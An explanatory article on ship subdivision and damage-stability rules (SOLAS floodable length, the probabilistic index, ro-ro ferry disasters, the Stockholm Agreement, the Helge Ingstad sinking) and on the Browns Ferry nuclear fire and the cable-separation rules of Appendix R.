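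Open doors might also have had drawbacks for the Titanic itself. Water in the engine rooms would have threatened the machinery that powered the lights and pumps. Water that can run from side to side makes a ship less stable. TU Hamburg's *The Sinking sequence of RMS TITANIC* describes a simulation in which the ship might have capsized near the end if the passage walls had not obstructed the water.

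### Floodable length and the factor of subdivision

Governments adopted the first SOLAS convention in January 1914. The 1948 version set the distance between bulkheads in two steps, starting with the *floodable length*. A later text reprinted in acts.co.za's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* defines this as the greatest length of hull, centred on a given point, that can flood without submerging the ship beyond the "margin line". Johansen and Gudmestad, in *Revisiting Unsinkable Ships*, put that line at least 76 millimetres (3 inches) below the deck at the top of the bulkheads. On a large ship, this margin was thinner than the one the 1891 committee had required.

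The floodable length varies along the ship and with its draught and cargo, so designers calculated it at many points and plotted the results as a curve.

The second step, set out in the convention's text at the National Library of New Zealand, was to multiply the floodable length by a *factor of subdivision*. This gave the longest compartment permitted at that point along the ship. The factor varied with the ship's length and service, and the requirements were strictest for long ships that mainly carried passengers.

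Suppose the floodable length is 120 feet throughout the middle of a ship. A factor of 1 permits compartments of 120 feet, and the ship can survive with one of them flooded. A factor of 0.5 permits compartments of 60 feet, so the ship can survive with two adjacent compartments flooded. A factor of 0.6 permits compartments of 72 feet. Two adjacent compartments could then total 144 feet, which is more than the floodable length, so the ship can still survive only one flooded compartment despite its extra bulkheads.

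The extra bulkheads can even make the ship less safe. If a collision opens a 20-foot hole at a random place in the middle of the ship, the chance that the hole spans a bulkhead is 20/120, or 17%, when the bulkheads are 120 feet apart, and 28% when they are 72 feet apart. At either spacing, a hole that spans a bulkhead floods two compartments and sinks the ship. At 60 feet the chance rises to 33%, but the ship stays afloat with two compartments flooded. Reducing the spacing from 120 feet to 72 therefore makes this accident more likely to sink the ship, and the full benefit comes only at 60 feet.

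### Adding up the chances of survival

The newer method gives a ship credit for surviving each kind of damage in proportion to how likely that damage is. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency responsible for SOLAS, accepted a version of it as an alternative for passenger ships in 1973. Amendments that took effect in 2009 made it the general rule for new passenger ships and larger dry cargo ships. The amendments also removed floodable length, the factor of subdivision and the margin line from the passenger ship rules, as the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency explains in its *Instructions for the Guidance of Surveyors on Damage Stability* (2023).

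Designers divide the ship into zones and list every zone, or group of adjoining zones, that a collision could flood. For each case they work out p, the chance that a collision causes exactly that damage, and s, the chance that the ship survives it. The *attained index* is the sum of the products:

A = Σ p × s

The ship passes if A is at least as large as the *required index*, R. A ship with only three zones might have these values:

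| Zones flooded | p | s | p × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rear | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Front and middle | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Middle and rear | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | A = 0.88 |

To raise A, the designer could improve the ship's stability with two zones flooded. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 for both pairs would raise A to 0.92. A cannot exceed 0.96 unless the ship has some chance of surviving damage to all three zones. In the earlier example of the 20-foot hole, A would be 0.83 with bulkheads every 120 feet, 0.72 at 72 feet and 1 at 60 feet. Unlike the factor of subdivision, the new method shows that placing bulkheads closer together can make a ship less likely to survive.

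The values of p come from statistics on past collisions and depend on where the boundaries lie. The values of s come from calculations of how the flooded ship would float. One of the main formulas, in IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2017), is

s = K × (GZ/0.12 × range/16)^¼

GZ is the greatest righting lever, in metres. This lever is the horizontal distance between the downward pull of the ship's weight and the upward push of the water, and it turns a leaning ship back towards upright. The range is the number of degrees over which the lever has this effect. Values above 0.12 metres and 16 degrees do not raise s further, and these thresholds are higher for ferries when the damage involves a vehicle deck. K falls from 1 to 0 as the angle at which a passenger ship comes to rest increases from 7 to 15 degrees. If K is 1 but both the lever and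 the range are half the full values, s is 0.71. The rules also require checks of the stages of flooding before the ship comes to rest, and set s to zero if water covers certain escape hatches or if the crew can no longer reach the controls for the watertight doors.

Designers repeat the calculation for three loading conditions. The two deeper draughts each count for 40% of A and the lightest for 20%. On a passenger ship, the result for each draught must also reach at least 0.9R, so good results when the ship is nearly empty can't offset very poor results when it is fully loaded.

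IMO's *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability* start from the principle that two ships with the same A are equally safe. But a ship with a high A can still have a weak spot. Suppose the three-zone ship always survived damage to the middle and rear together, but had only an 84% chance of surviving damage to the front alone. If the other values stayed the same, A would again be 0.88. IMO therefore kept a separate requirement that passenger ships survive specified minor damage wherever it occurs along the hull.

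### What R depends on

For passenger ships ordered since 1 January 2020, R depends only on N, the number of people on board.

| People on board | Required index R | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 400 | 0.722 | 0.722 for 200 people |
| 400 to 1,350 | N/7,580 + 0.66923 | 0.801 for 1,000 people |
| 1,351 to 6,000 | 0.0369 × ln(N + 89.048) + 0.579 | 0.876 for 3,000 people |
| More than 6,000 | 1 − (852.5 + 0.03875N)/(N + 5,000) | 0.911 for 8,000 people |

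The three-zone ship, with its A of 0.88, could carry just under 3,400 people. Before 2020, R also depended on the ship's length and on its lifeboats, as RINA's *SOLAS 2020* (2021) explains. Türk Loydu's *Required subdivision index R for special purpose ships* (2017) reproduces the older type of formula:

R = 1 − 5,000/(L + 2.5N + 15,225)

L is the length in metres, and N is the number of people, with anyone who lacks a lifeboat place counted twice. For a ship 300 metres long with 3,400 people and a lifeboat place for each, R is 0.79. If only half of them had places, it would be 0.82. An owner who provided fewer lifeboat places therefore had to divide the ship better, which resembles the old British exchange between bulkheads and boats. The 2020 rule requires 0.88 in both cases. For the ship with places for everyone, this reduces the share of collision damage that it is allowed not to survive,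 as measured by the index, from 21% to 12%.

The European Union considered the new values too low for smaller car ferries. In March 2023 the European Parliament agreed to a higher requirement for ferries with up to 1,350 people on board. A ferry carrying 400 would need an index of 0.784 instead of 0.722.

### What the index leaves out

According to IMO's notes, the index A is a way of comparing ships, and the statistics are too limited and the calculation too simplified to give an exact probability. An A of 0.88 therefore does not mean that a ship has an 88% chance of surviving its next accident. The index covers only flooding after a collision. Separate rules protect the bow and the bottom, but the Titanic was damaged by scraping along an iceberg. Bulian, Cardinale and colleagues (2023) describe an industry project that calculates one index for collisions, another for damage to the bottom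 in a grounding, and a third for contact along the side.

The index also leaves out how quickly a ship is lost. A ship that capsizes in ten minutes and one that sinks upright in nearly three hours both count as lost, although far more people could escape from the second. Vassalos, Paterson and Mauro (2022) argue that the index therefore cannot show the value of measures that slow the flooding or speed up evacuation. They add that it also leaves out where a ship operates and how strong its structure is, so a ferry in a sheltered strait and one on the open ocean can receive the same score.

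The 2020 requirements apply mainly to new ships, and older ones can remain in service under the rules that applied when they were built. *From the Titanic era to the AI era* (2025) warns that many existing ships therefore operate to lower standards, and argues that regulators have concentrated on containing damage and neglected accident prevention.

The calculation also relies on the crew having closed the doors. Designers need not count an opening as a route for water if it has a remotely operated sliding watertight door and the door is closed. A ship that sails with such a door open keeps the same calculated A, even though a collision could then flood a compartment that the designer assumed would stay dry.

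## Openings in the divisions: car ferries and the frigate Helge Ingstad

A car ferry has lorry-sized doors in its bow or stern that open onto a deck with no bulkheads. In 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized after sailing with its bow door open, and in 1994 the Estonia sank after a storm tore off its outer bow door. Governments then argued over how much water a ferry should be able to carry on its vehicle deck without capsizing. Warships have many more bulkheads, but these stop flooding only if their doors are closed. The Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad sank after a collision in 2018, although investigators calculated that it would have stayed afloat if the crew had closed its doors and hatches.

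### A deck without walls

On a roll-on/roll-off (ro-ro) ship, drivers board at one end and leave at the other. The idea began with trains, and a ferry with rails on its deck was crossing the Firth of Forth in 1851. Shipowners adopted it for road vehicles in the late 1940s, after armies had used similar landing craft for tanks. IMO (1997) names speed as the great advantage, since vehicles can drive off within minutes of arrival. Before ro-ros, motorists taking a car abroad had to wait for a crane to lower it into the hold.

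Dover handled 10,000 cars a year by crane before it opened its first two drive-on berths in 1953. In the berths' first year, it handled more than 100,000. Traffic grew to over 2.5 million vehicles a year by 1985 and more than 4.5 million by 1994. IMO's *Safety of ro-ro ferries* puts the world's ferry traffic at about 4.27 billion passengers and 373 million vehicles a year, similar in size to commercial aviation.

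A fixed bulkhead across the vehicle deck would stop vehicles driving from one door to the other. Below that deck, a passenger ferry has watertight bulkheads like any other passenger ship, and SOLAS requires the vehicle deck to be above the waterline. The deck therefore acts as a lid on the compartments, but water or fire above it can spread over almost the whole length and width of the ship.

Some governments wanted to go further, and in 1973 they argued at IMO that lorry drivers were not passengers because they were on board to look after cargo. A freight ferry with many drivers would then no longer have counted as a passenger ship, and its builder could have added another vehicle deck below the waterline with hardly any bulkheads across it. The majority refused, but two years later IMO allowed passenger ships to have watertight doors for vehicles in the bulkheads below the main vehicle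 deck, provided they met stricter requirements in other respects.

### Shallow water on a wide deck

Water on a deck is dangerous mainly because it moves. When the ship leans, the water runs to the lower side, and its weight makes the ship lean further. Naval architects call this the free-surface effect.

Its size depends above all on the width of the deck. Imagine a thin layer of water on a rectangular deck of length l and width b, on a ship that leans by a small angle φ, measured in radians. The surface of the water stays level, so at a distance x from the centreline the layer becomes deeper by xφ on the low side and shallower by xφ on the high side. The extra water on the low side also acts at a distance x from the centreline, so its turning effect is proportional to x². Adding this up across the whole deck gives

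turning effect = weight of a cubic metre of water × φ × l × b³/12

The effect grows with the cube of the deck's width because a wider deck holds more water, the water level changes more at its edges, and the water acts on a longer lever. Doubling the width would make the effect eight times as large.

The ship's own stability works against this. At small angles the righting lever, which the SOLAS formula for survival also uses, is equal to GM × φ. GM is the *metacentric height*, a length that depends on the shape of the hull and the height of its centre of gravity. The moving water reduces it:

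loss of GM = density of water × l × b³ ÷ (12 × mass of the ship)

Take an imaginary ferry of 12,000 tonnes with a GM of 2 metres and a vehicle deck 130 metres long and 20 metres wide.

| Vehicle deck | Loss of GM |
|---|---|
| No walls, all wet | 7.4 m |
| One lengthwise wall down the middle, both sides wet | 1.9 m |
| Three crosswise barriers, one of the four sections wet | 1.9 m |
| Three crosswise barriers, all four sections wet | 7.4 m |

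Without walls, the ferry loses far more than the 2 metres it has and cannot stay upright. How far it leans depends on the depth of the water, which is not in the formula. Once the high side of the deck is dry, little water is left to run across. With 10 centimetres of water, about 270 tonnes, this ferry would settle at a lean of roughly 5 degrees. With 50 centimetres it would lean more than 20 degrees, and the low edge of the deck would drop more than 3 metres, probably below the surface of the sea, where any opening would let in more water.

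A lengthwise wall cuts the loss to a quarter, because each of the two halves of the deck has an eighth of the original effect. This is just enough to keep the imaginary ferry upright. The wall leaves the traffic lanes clear, but it can trap water on one side, which is why the 1891 committee asked for valves in such walls. Crosswise barriers do not narrow the wet area, so they help only by keeping part of the deck dry. They also block the lanes, so builders have to make them as gates that the crew must open and shut in every port.

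### The Herald of Free Enterprise and the Estonia

IMO had considered the problem before either disaster. In 1976 France proposed special rules for cargo ro-ros, including a higher minimum height of the deck above the water. The following year an IMO sub-committee decided that the ships' subdivision and stability needed no special treatment. Members were still worried about loose water from leaks or fire hoses in a long open space, and IMO responded in 1983 by requiring drains.

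On 6 March 1987 the Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow door open. The sea flooded the vehicle deck, and the ferry capsized just outside the port. The British government's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015) puts the number of deaths at 193, five more than the formal investigation could confirm in 1987. The hull had not been holed, but the bulkheads were below the vehicle deck and could not stop water that came in above them.

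IMO's members adopted the first new rules within about a year, requiring indicators on the bridge for every door that could let in a major flood, and cameras or sensors to detect leaks. The 1891 committee had already asked for indicators on bulkhead doors. A second set of rules, SOLAS 90, applied to passenger ships built after April 1990. It limited a damaged ship's lean to 15 degrees and required crews to lock the loading doors before sailing. British researchers found that a ship built to this standard should survive the prescribed damage in moderate seas, with a significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of the waves) of up to 1.5 metres.

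The Estonia met a severe storm in the Baltic on the night of 28 September 1994. The waves tore off its visor, the outer bow door, and water collected on the vehicle deck until the ship rolled over. It sank completely, unlike the Herald, which came to rest on its side in shallow water. Most passengers had been asleep. The Estonian Safety Investigation Bureau gives the official figures as 852 dead out of 989 people on board.

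The Estonia sailed with its bow door closed, and indicator lights do not show how much force a closed door can withstand. The loading ramp, folded upright behind the visor, should have provided a second barrier. But the original investigators concluded in 1997 that the falling visor pulled the ramp open, because the top of the ramp fitted into a housing on the visor. A single failure therefore defeated both barriers. IMO's members later agreed that a ferry should always have an inner door behind its bow door or visor.

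After video published in 2020 showed a breach in the starboard side of the wreck, the three countries concerned re-examined the case. They confirmed that the bow had collapsed and rejected theories of an explosion or a collision, according to Reuters' *Bow failure caused 1994 Estonia ferry disaster, final report shows* (2025). The ferry publisher Shippax (2026) reports that they attributed the breach to contact with the seabed. The Swedish and Estonian authorities also concluded that the ship had not been seaworthy, partly because nobody had inspected the structure closely enough to find its weaknesses.

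### An average loss rate and a third of the deaths

Passenger ro-ros were a small fraction of the world's shipping, but they accounted for a third of the deaths in accidents at sea between 1989 and 1994 (1,544 of 4,583). Yet the IMO reports that their loss rate in 1994 was 2.3 per thousand ships, the same as the average for all ships.

These figures are weaker evidence about the open deck than they seem. The Estonia alone accounts for more than half of the 1,544 deaths, and without it the share falls below a fifth. A ferry also carries hundreds of people, while a cargo ship has a crew of perhaps twenty, so each ferry loss would kill more people even if the two ships were equally well divided.

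An earlier study by Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian ship classification society, is more useful here because it covers the causes of losses. It examined 341 accidents to ro-ros of all kinds between 1965 and 1982, 36 of which ended in the loss of the ship. Collisions caused 25% of these losses, compared with 9% for other ships. Of the ro-ros that capsized or sank after a collision, 60% did so in less than ten minutes. That is too little time for an orderly evacuation, since SOLAS allows a crew up to 30 minutes from the order to abandon ship to load and launch the survival craft.

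The same study found that ro-ros as a group had less than half the total loss rate of the world fleet. Nearly all the ships lost were shorter than 110 metres, and passenger ferries did better than freight-only ones. The evidence suggests that ro-ros were not especially likely to have a fatal accident, but that water on the vehicle deck could sink one before people had time to leave.

### The owners' case on cost

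At first, SOLAS 90 applied only to new ships. In 1992 Britain proposed extending it to existing ferries by 2004, starting with the worst. Owners pointed to Britain's own estimate of an average £650,000 a ship, and according to one paper submitted to IMO, costs would reach a "prohibitive magnitude". Most governments chose a weaker standard and gave owners up to 11 years to meet it. The first deadline, for the least safe ships, fell on 1 October 1994, three days after the Estonia sank.

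After the Estonia sank, a panel of experts advised IMO that ferries should meet SOLAS 90 even with up to 50 centimetres of water on the vehicle deck. Britain then studied 12 of its ferries and estimated the cost for its whole international fleet.

| Requirement | Average cost per ship affected | Cost for the British fleet |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAS 90 | £1.02 million | £23.6 million |
| 50 cm of water on deck as well | £0.79 million | £28.6 million |
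| Both | | £52.1 million |

Besides the expense of conversion, changes to the vehicle deck could leave less room for lorries and slow the quick turnarounds in port that had made ro-ros successful. Britain estimated that, including these losses, the panel's extra requirement would cost about 5% of a ship's gross annual revenue. Other governments said that they would have to scrap many ferries, or that their waters were too calm to justify the expense.

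Nobody compared these costs with the number of lives the change might save. IMO had told the panel to consider accidents that were improbable but unacceptable, and the panel had no time for a cost-benefit analysis. The objection about calm water was reasonable, because waves lift water onto the deck of a damaged ferry. The claims about scrapping are harder to judge, because six of the 12 British ferries already met SOLAS 90, but small ships had less room to spare for any change.

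### The Stockholm Agreement and the 2020 rules

Governments agreed on a compromise in November 1995. All existing ferries would have to meet the full SOLAS 90 standard by 2005, and new ferries carrying 400 people or more would have to survive with two compartments flooded. Governments left the proposal for water on deck out of SOLAS but allowed countries to agree to impose it on ferries sailing between their own ports. Several north European governments did so in the Stockholm Agreement, which took effect in April 1997 and gave owners until October 2002 to adapt their ships. The European Union later applied the same requirements to ferries on international voyages to its ports.

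The Agreement sets the depth of water according to how high the vehicle deck remains above the sea after the damage. If this height, the *residual freeboard*, is less than 0.3 metres, the designer must assume 50 centimetres of water. If it is 2 metres or more, the designer can assume none. Between these limits

depth of water = 0.5 × (2 − residual freeboard) ÷ 1.7

A damaged ferry with its deck 1 metre above the sea must therefore cope with 29 centimetres of water. The depth also depends on the route. The full depth applies where the significant wave height is 4 metres or more, and it falls steadily to zero at 1.5 metres. At 2.75 metres, the same ferry must cope with 15 centimetres. An owner can prove that a ferry complies by calculation or by flooding a scale model in a wave tank.

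Jasionowski (2011), in *Study of the specific damage stability parameters of Ro-Ro passenger vessels*, concluded that neither the Agreement nor the SOLAS rules of 2009 were enough to prevent a disaster. The rules allowed a ship to have no stability left in typically 10% of possible flooding cases, so it would capsize quickly even in calm water. In about another 20%, it would have some stability, but not enough for waves of up to 4 metres. Models capsized in 134 of 385 tank tests, but the researchers chose the damage and the waves, so that proportion does not predict what would happen in real accidents. With one to three flooding accidents a year among about 1,500 ferries, the 10% alone would mean a rapid capsize every three to ten years.

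The SOLAS rules of 2020 dealt with part of this. For damage that involves the vehicle deck, a ship now gets full credit for survival only if its righting lever reaches 0.20 metres and lasts over 20 degrees, compared with 0.12 metres and 16 degrees before. Cichowicz, Olufsen and Vassalos (2019), in *Ro-Ro passenger ships*, explain how these numbers relate to the sea. The highest waves in which the damaged ship should survive are

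critical wave height = 4 m × (lever ÷ 0.20) × (range ÷ 20)

A ferry that only just met the old thresholds counted as safe in waves of 4 metres. The new formula lowers that limit to 1.9 metres and the ferry's credit for surviving that damage from 1 to 0.83. The credit falls much less than the wave height because most collisions happen in fairly calm seas. Cichowicz and colleagues compared both sets of thresholds with tank tests made for the Stockholm Agreement. The old thresholds were nearly always more lenient than the test results. The new ones matched the results much better, though with considerable scatter.

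Which rules are stricter depends on the size of the ship. Most of the sample ferries carrying more than 1,350 people that complied with the Agreement would fail the 2020 rules. Below that number most would pass, often with their existing margins, so the Agreement is more demanding for many smaller ferries. Unlike the index A, the Agreement also tests the worst case directly.

Cichowicz and colleagues describe the required index as a political compromise. IMO lowered the index twice, mainly for ships with fewer than 1,000 people. For a ferry with 400 people, the formulas in their paper give 0.839 under the researchers' recommendation, 0.784 after the first reduction and 0.722 under the final rule. The European Union's later requirement matches the 0.784 figure.

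### The frigate Helge Ingstad

Early on 8 November 2018, the Helge Ingstad collided with the oil tanker Sola TS in a fjord on the west coast of Norway. About ten minutes later, the frigate ran aground. All 137 people on board survived, but the ship sank.

The frigate Helge Ingstad had 13 watertight compartments. Its design rules required it to survive a hole 18.2 metres long anywhere along the hull, which could open up to three compartments. The collision tore open the side along five compartments, at the level of the upper decks. In the aft generator room, the lowest part of the tear was 26 centimetres above the waterline. Water entering through other parts of the tear made the ship settle. By the time it ran aground, it had about 178 tonnes of water inside, and that point in the generator room was 5 centimetres below the surface.

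In a preliminary report later that month, investigators stressed that water had run from the generator room into the gear room through the hollow propeller shafts, bypassing the bulkhead between them. This was alarming because water could spread this way even with every door closed, and the navy had other frigates of the same design.

The final report reached a different conclusion about why the ship sank. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) used a computer model to calculate the flooding in stages. It flooded the damaged compartments, checked which openings were then under water, and flooded the spaces behind them. It repeated this until the ship capsized or no further openings went under. NSIA did this for several versions of the accident.

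| Doors and hatches | Other conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As the crew left them | Water passes through the shafts | Capsizes |
| As the crew left them | Shafts watertight | Capsizes |
| All closed | Water passes through the shafts | Floats, leaning 35 degrees |
| All closed | Water passes through the shafts; aftmost compartment also flooded | Floats, leaning 56 degrees |
| All closed | Shafts watertight | Floats in a better position |

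Whether the ship sank depended on whether its doors and hatches were open, not on whether the shafts were sealed. The grounding made no difference either, because the flooded stern would have sunk far enough to lift the bow off the seabed.

With its openings closed, the frigate would have stayed afloat but leaned at 35 degrees, more than twice the 15 degrees that the design rules allowed. People could hardly have worked on board, although salvage crews would have had a floating ship to recover. The calculation assumes that the crew could have closed every opening that the collision had left usable. It also does not reproduce the actual sinking, because tugs pushed the frigate towards the shore before the flooding became critical. Even so, closing the openings made a large difference in the calculation, whereas the Titanic inquiry found that open doors had no appreciable effect.

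### Why the crew left the doors and hatches open

NSIA's *Part two report on the collision between the frigate HNoMS ‘Helge Ingstad’* (2021) found that even before the collision, the ship had not been closed up to the level ordered for the passage. Afterwards, the crew had a reason to keep some doors and hatches open, because they were fighting the flooding with portable pumps whose hoses and power cables had to pass between decks and compartments.

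The crew never managed to use the fixed pumping system effectively, partly because some of its valves leaked and others lay under bolted-down floor grates. NSIA concluded that the flooding would eventually have overwhelmed the system even if it had worked. The crew kept boundaries open for pumping, which could at best have delayed the ship's loss. Closing the boundaries would probably have prevented it.

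The crew had little means of knowing this. Only two people on board thoroughly understood stability, and the crew had no working computer tool to show whether the damaged ship would stay afloat. The navy had given them too little realistic training in complex damage, and had not taught them how much the ship's survival depended on closing it up. When they concluded that the frigate was lost, they left without closing it up. NSIA considered the decision to evacuate understandable, given what they knew and the danger to their lives. Closing the ship would have required people to stay below, or go back down, in the dark.

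The aftmost compartment included the Q-deck, a working deck that the crew used in port and in some combat operations, with many hatches and doors. The designers had assumed that this deck would be watertight. With everything else closed, flooding its compartment increased the calculated lean from 35 degrees to 56. But nobody had set up a way to pass that assumption on to the people who would operate the ship, and some of the deck's hatches had to stay open while they worked there. The standard tests for watertight doors and hatches had also failed to find where the deck leaked. NSIA recommended that the navy and the defence procurement agency review all the design assumptions for the ships and make sure that each one held at sea.

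## The Browns Ferry fire and the separation of nuclear safety cables

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If the cooling stops, the fuel can melt. Plants therefore have duplicate cooling systems, but at Browns Ferry in Alabama the control cables for the duplicate systems ran close together. On 22 March 1975, a fire that began at a hole in a wall burned cables from both systems. The operators kept the reactors cool, partly with pumps meant for other purposes. US regulators then required plant owners to separate such cables with fire barriers or distance, but many owners took decades to comply.

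### Two sets of safety equipment

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, was running two reactors at Browns Ferry at full power that day and building a third. American plants typically have two redundant sets of safety equipment, or "trains", called Division I and Division II.

Units 1 and 2 shared a control room. Their cables ran down through its floor into a cable spreading room, where they fanned out towards the equipment. *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions* (Taylor and McGrattan, 2025) reports that a typical reactor of this type contains about 580 kilometres of cable. Some crowding is hard to avoid, because operators need to control the whole plant from one place.

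Regulators knew of this risk. Since 1971 they had required owners to place safety equipment to limit the effects of fire, and in February 1974 they issued guidance on keeping electrical systems physically independent, according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). But TVA had received its construction permit in 1966. *Fire When Not Ready* (Lochbaum, 2015), a critical account published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reproduces an official memo written about a year before the fire, warning that the plant's cable installations met neither the intent of its safety reports nor good industry practice.

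### A candle at a hole in the wall

Cables ran between the spreading room and the Unit 1 reactor building through a four-foot-square opening in a concrete wall. The builders had sealed the gaps with polyurethane foam, which is flammable, and the design called for a fire-retardant coating over the foam. Workers had broken the seal to add cables for a design change. On 22 March they were resealing the opening and had not yet applied the coating.

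The plant kept the air pressure in the reactor building slightly below that in the spreading room, so that air would leak inwards instead of carrying radioactive material out. To find leaks, the workers held a candle to the seal and watched the flame. They felt a strong draught, pushed foam sheet into the gap and tested it again with the candle. This time the foam caught fire. The wall was a barrier against fire as well as radioactivity, but the pressure difference that helped contain radioactive material drew the flames through it.

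The workers beat the fire with a flashlight, stuffed rags into the hole and emptied extinguishers at it. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), issued 12 days later, they apparently did not realise that it was spreading on the other side. In the spreading room it never got more than a few feet from the hole. Nuclear Engineering International gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
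| 12:20 p.m. | The foam catches fire |
| 12:34 p.m. | The shift engineer hears of a fire in the reactor building |
| 1:45 p.m. | The fire department from the town of Athens arrives |
| 4:20 p.m. | The fire in the spreading room is out, after three discharges of carbon dioxide |
| 7:00 p.m. | Plant staff allow the fire department to use water in the reactor building |
| 7:45 p.m. | The fire is out |

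The firefighters waited more than five hours for permission to use water because plant staff thought it too risky on electrical equipment, a view the regulators had encouraged. By the late 1960s, fire experts preferred water even around cables because it cools a fire as well as smothering it. But the Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator until January 1975, feared that water would cause short circuits and disable the backup safety systems. According to an NRC history, the commission encouraged plants to install carbon dioxide systems instead. The spreading room at Browns Ferry had no fire hoses.

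The fear of using water had some basis, since the later fire rules also require protection against firefighting damage to both trains. At Browns Ferry, however, waiting was much worse. Once the firefighters used a single hose, they put the fire out within half an hour.

### Cooling the reactors

The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, of which 628 were safety-related. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems, and Unit 2 lost many of its. Indicator lights in the control room gave false readings while circuits in both divisions failed.

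The operators shut Unit 1 down by hand. They still had a condensate booster pump, which normally helps return condensed steam to the reactor, but it could not push water in against full operating pressure. They opened relief valves by remote control to lower the pressure, then used the booster pump together with the pumps that serve the control rods. Unit 2 was in less trouble. A separate cooling system supplied it for the first hour, and after lowering the pressure the operators used its normal shutdown cooling.

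Nuclear Engineering International reports that the water in Unit 1 fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. Lochbaum puts the lowest level at an estimated 18 inches above the fuel. By either figure, the fuel stayed under water, and the reactor was not damaged.

*Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear Power Complex*, by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, says that station engineers privately credited "sheer luck". This explanation undervalues the operators' skill, but they could improvise only because the fire had left some valves and pumps working.

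### Why the spare systems failed

Redundancy failed at Browns Ferry because the cables of redundant safety systems ran through the same space. Suppose each of two cooling systems fails to start one time in 100 when operators need it. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But if, one time in 1,000, a fire has burned through the space where both systems' cables run and disabled them, both fail about 11 times in 10,000.

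| Arrangement | Chance that every system fails |
|---|---|
| Two systems, no fire | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two systems, cables together | 11 in 10,000 |
| Three systems, cables together | 10 in 10,000 |
| Two systems, cables apart, so that the fire disables only one | 1.1 in 10,000 |

A third system adds little safety if its cables follow the same route as those of the first two. Moving the cables of one of the first two to a separate route makes the plant about nine times safer than adding the third system would. These numbers are invented, but separating the cables is the better choice whenever a single fire that disables both systems is much more likely than two unrelated breakdowns.

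The fire also began at an opening that workers had made for maintenance, in a boundary that the plant's drawings showed as sound. The crew of the Helge Ingstad similarly kept doors and hatches open to do necessary work. The NRC asked owners in its bulletin to review whether such work should wait until a reactor was shut down. It also asked them to consider assigning someone with no other duty to watch the work and any unattended areas next to it, and giving that person a quick way to reach the control room. A person on the far side of the wall would probably have seen the flames within minutes.

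### The three protections in Appendix R

In November 1980 the NRC published a fire rule known as Appendix R, for plants licensed to operate before 1979. Its central requirement is that a single fire must leave undamaged one train of the equipment needed for hot shutdown, in which the nuclear reaction has stopped but the reactor is still hot. But a fire may damage both trains of the equipment for cooling the reactor down fully, provided staff can repair what they need within 72 hours.

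If cables or equipment of both hot-shutdown trains are in the same fire area outside the reactor's containment, the owner must choose one of three protections listed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| Separation between the two trains | Fire detectors and automatic suppression |
|---|---|
| A barrier with a three-hour fire rating | Not required |
| A barrier with a one-hour rating around one train | Required |
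| More than 20 feet of horizontal distance, with nothing combustible in between | Required |

At Browns Ferry, even a three-hour barrier would have reached its rated limit at about 3:20 p.m., more than three and a half hours before anyone used water on the fire. The rule therefore depends on firefighting as well as separation. A commenter asked why plants needed only a two-hour water supply, given how long the Browns Ferry fire had lasted. The NRC (1980) replied that it would not accept crews needing more than two hours to put out a fire that threatened safe shutdown.

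The separation also has to cover ordinary cables whose failure could interfere with the safety equipment. When insulation burns away, a live wire can touch another and send current down it. This fault, called a hot short, can start a pump or open a valve unintentionally. An owner who separated only the safety cables could still lose both trains through a third cable that ran past each of them.

The NRC specified the required protection instead of defining a standard fire, saying that nobody could predict how a fire would start and spread in a particular plant. Shipbuilding rules, by contrast, start from a hole of a given size. Where none of the three options is practical, as may be the case in a cable spreading room, the owner has to install fire detection and a fixed suppression system in that area and provide another way of shutting the reactor down that does not depend on anything there.

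According to Boulden (2024), in *Insights From 44 Years Of NRC Fire Protection Inspections*, Appendix R became a model for governments around the world.

### The owners' case on cost

Owners had already spent four years changing their plants under guidance that the NRC issued in 1976. Many told the agency that they had acted in good faith, that its staff had approved the changes, and that the changes protected the plants at least as well as the new rule would. They expected to spend heavily to replace approved work with something different but not necessarily better. They wanted a general statement of what they had to achieve, and most said that no operating plant could meet the proposed deadline.

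The NRC gave way on several points, extending the deadline and letting most approved work stand. But it would not accept earlier approvals for the separation of shutdown equipment, because new tests had changed its view of fire-retardant coatings, which staff had previously accepted without any minimum distance between redundant trains. It also refused to return to general wording, which had led to the disputes. Owners with unusual layouts could apply for an exemption, supported by a fire hazards analysis. The rule remained in force after Connecticut Light and Power challenged it in court.

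One observer estimated in 1976 that retrofitting American plants would cost $7 billion to $12 billion. The Browns Ferry fire cost about $10 million in direct damage and a further $300 million to $500 million, mostly for replacement power and the lost return on an idle plant. On those figures, the retrofits would have had to prevent 14 to 39 such fires to pay for themselves. But the estimate predates Appendix R, and nobody knows the real total. The comparison also leaves out the main reason for the rule, the risk that the next fire might melt a core. The NRC's first review group had itself advised balance, and did not think that every plant needed every improvement listed in its report, *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976).

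### Failed wraps and manual workarounds

Many owners wrapped the cables of one train in fire-resistant material, which was easier than moving them. Tests in the late 1980s and early 1990s showed that many of these wraps failed before their rated time. Lochbaum describes a wrap rated for one hour that lasted less than ten minutes.

Replacing the wraps or rerouting the cables would have been expensive. Many owners instead planned to send workers through the plant to operate valves and switches by hand if a fire burned both sets of cables. Appendix R allowed these manual actions only if the NRC had reviewed and approved them. According to Lochbaum, one plant reportedly relied on nearly 300 that the agency had never approved.

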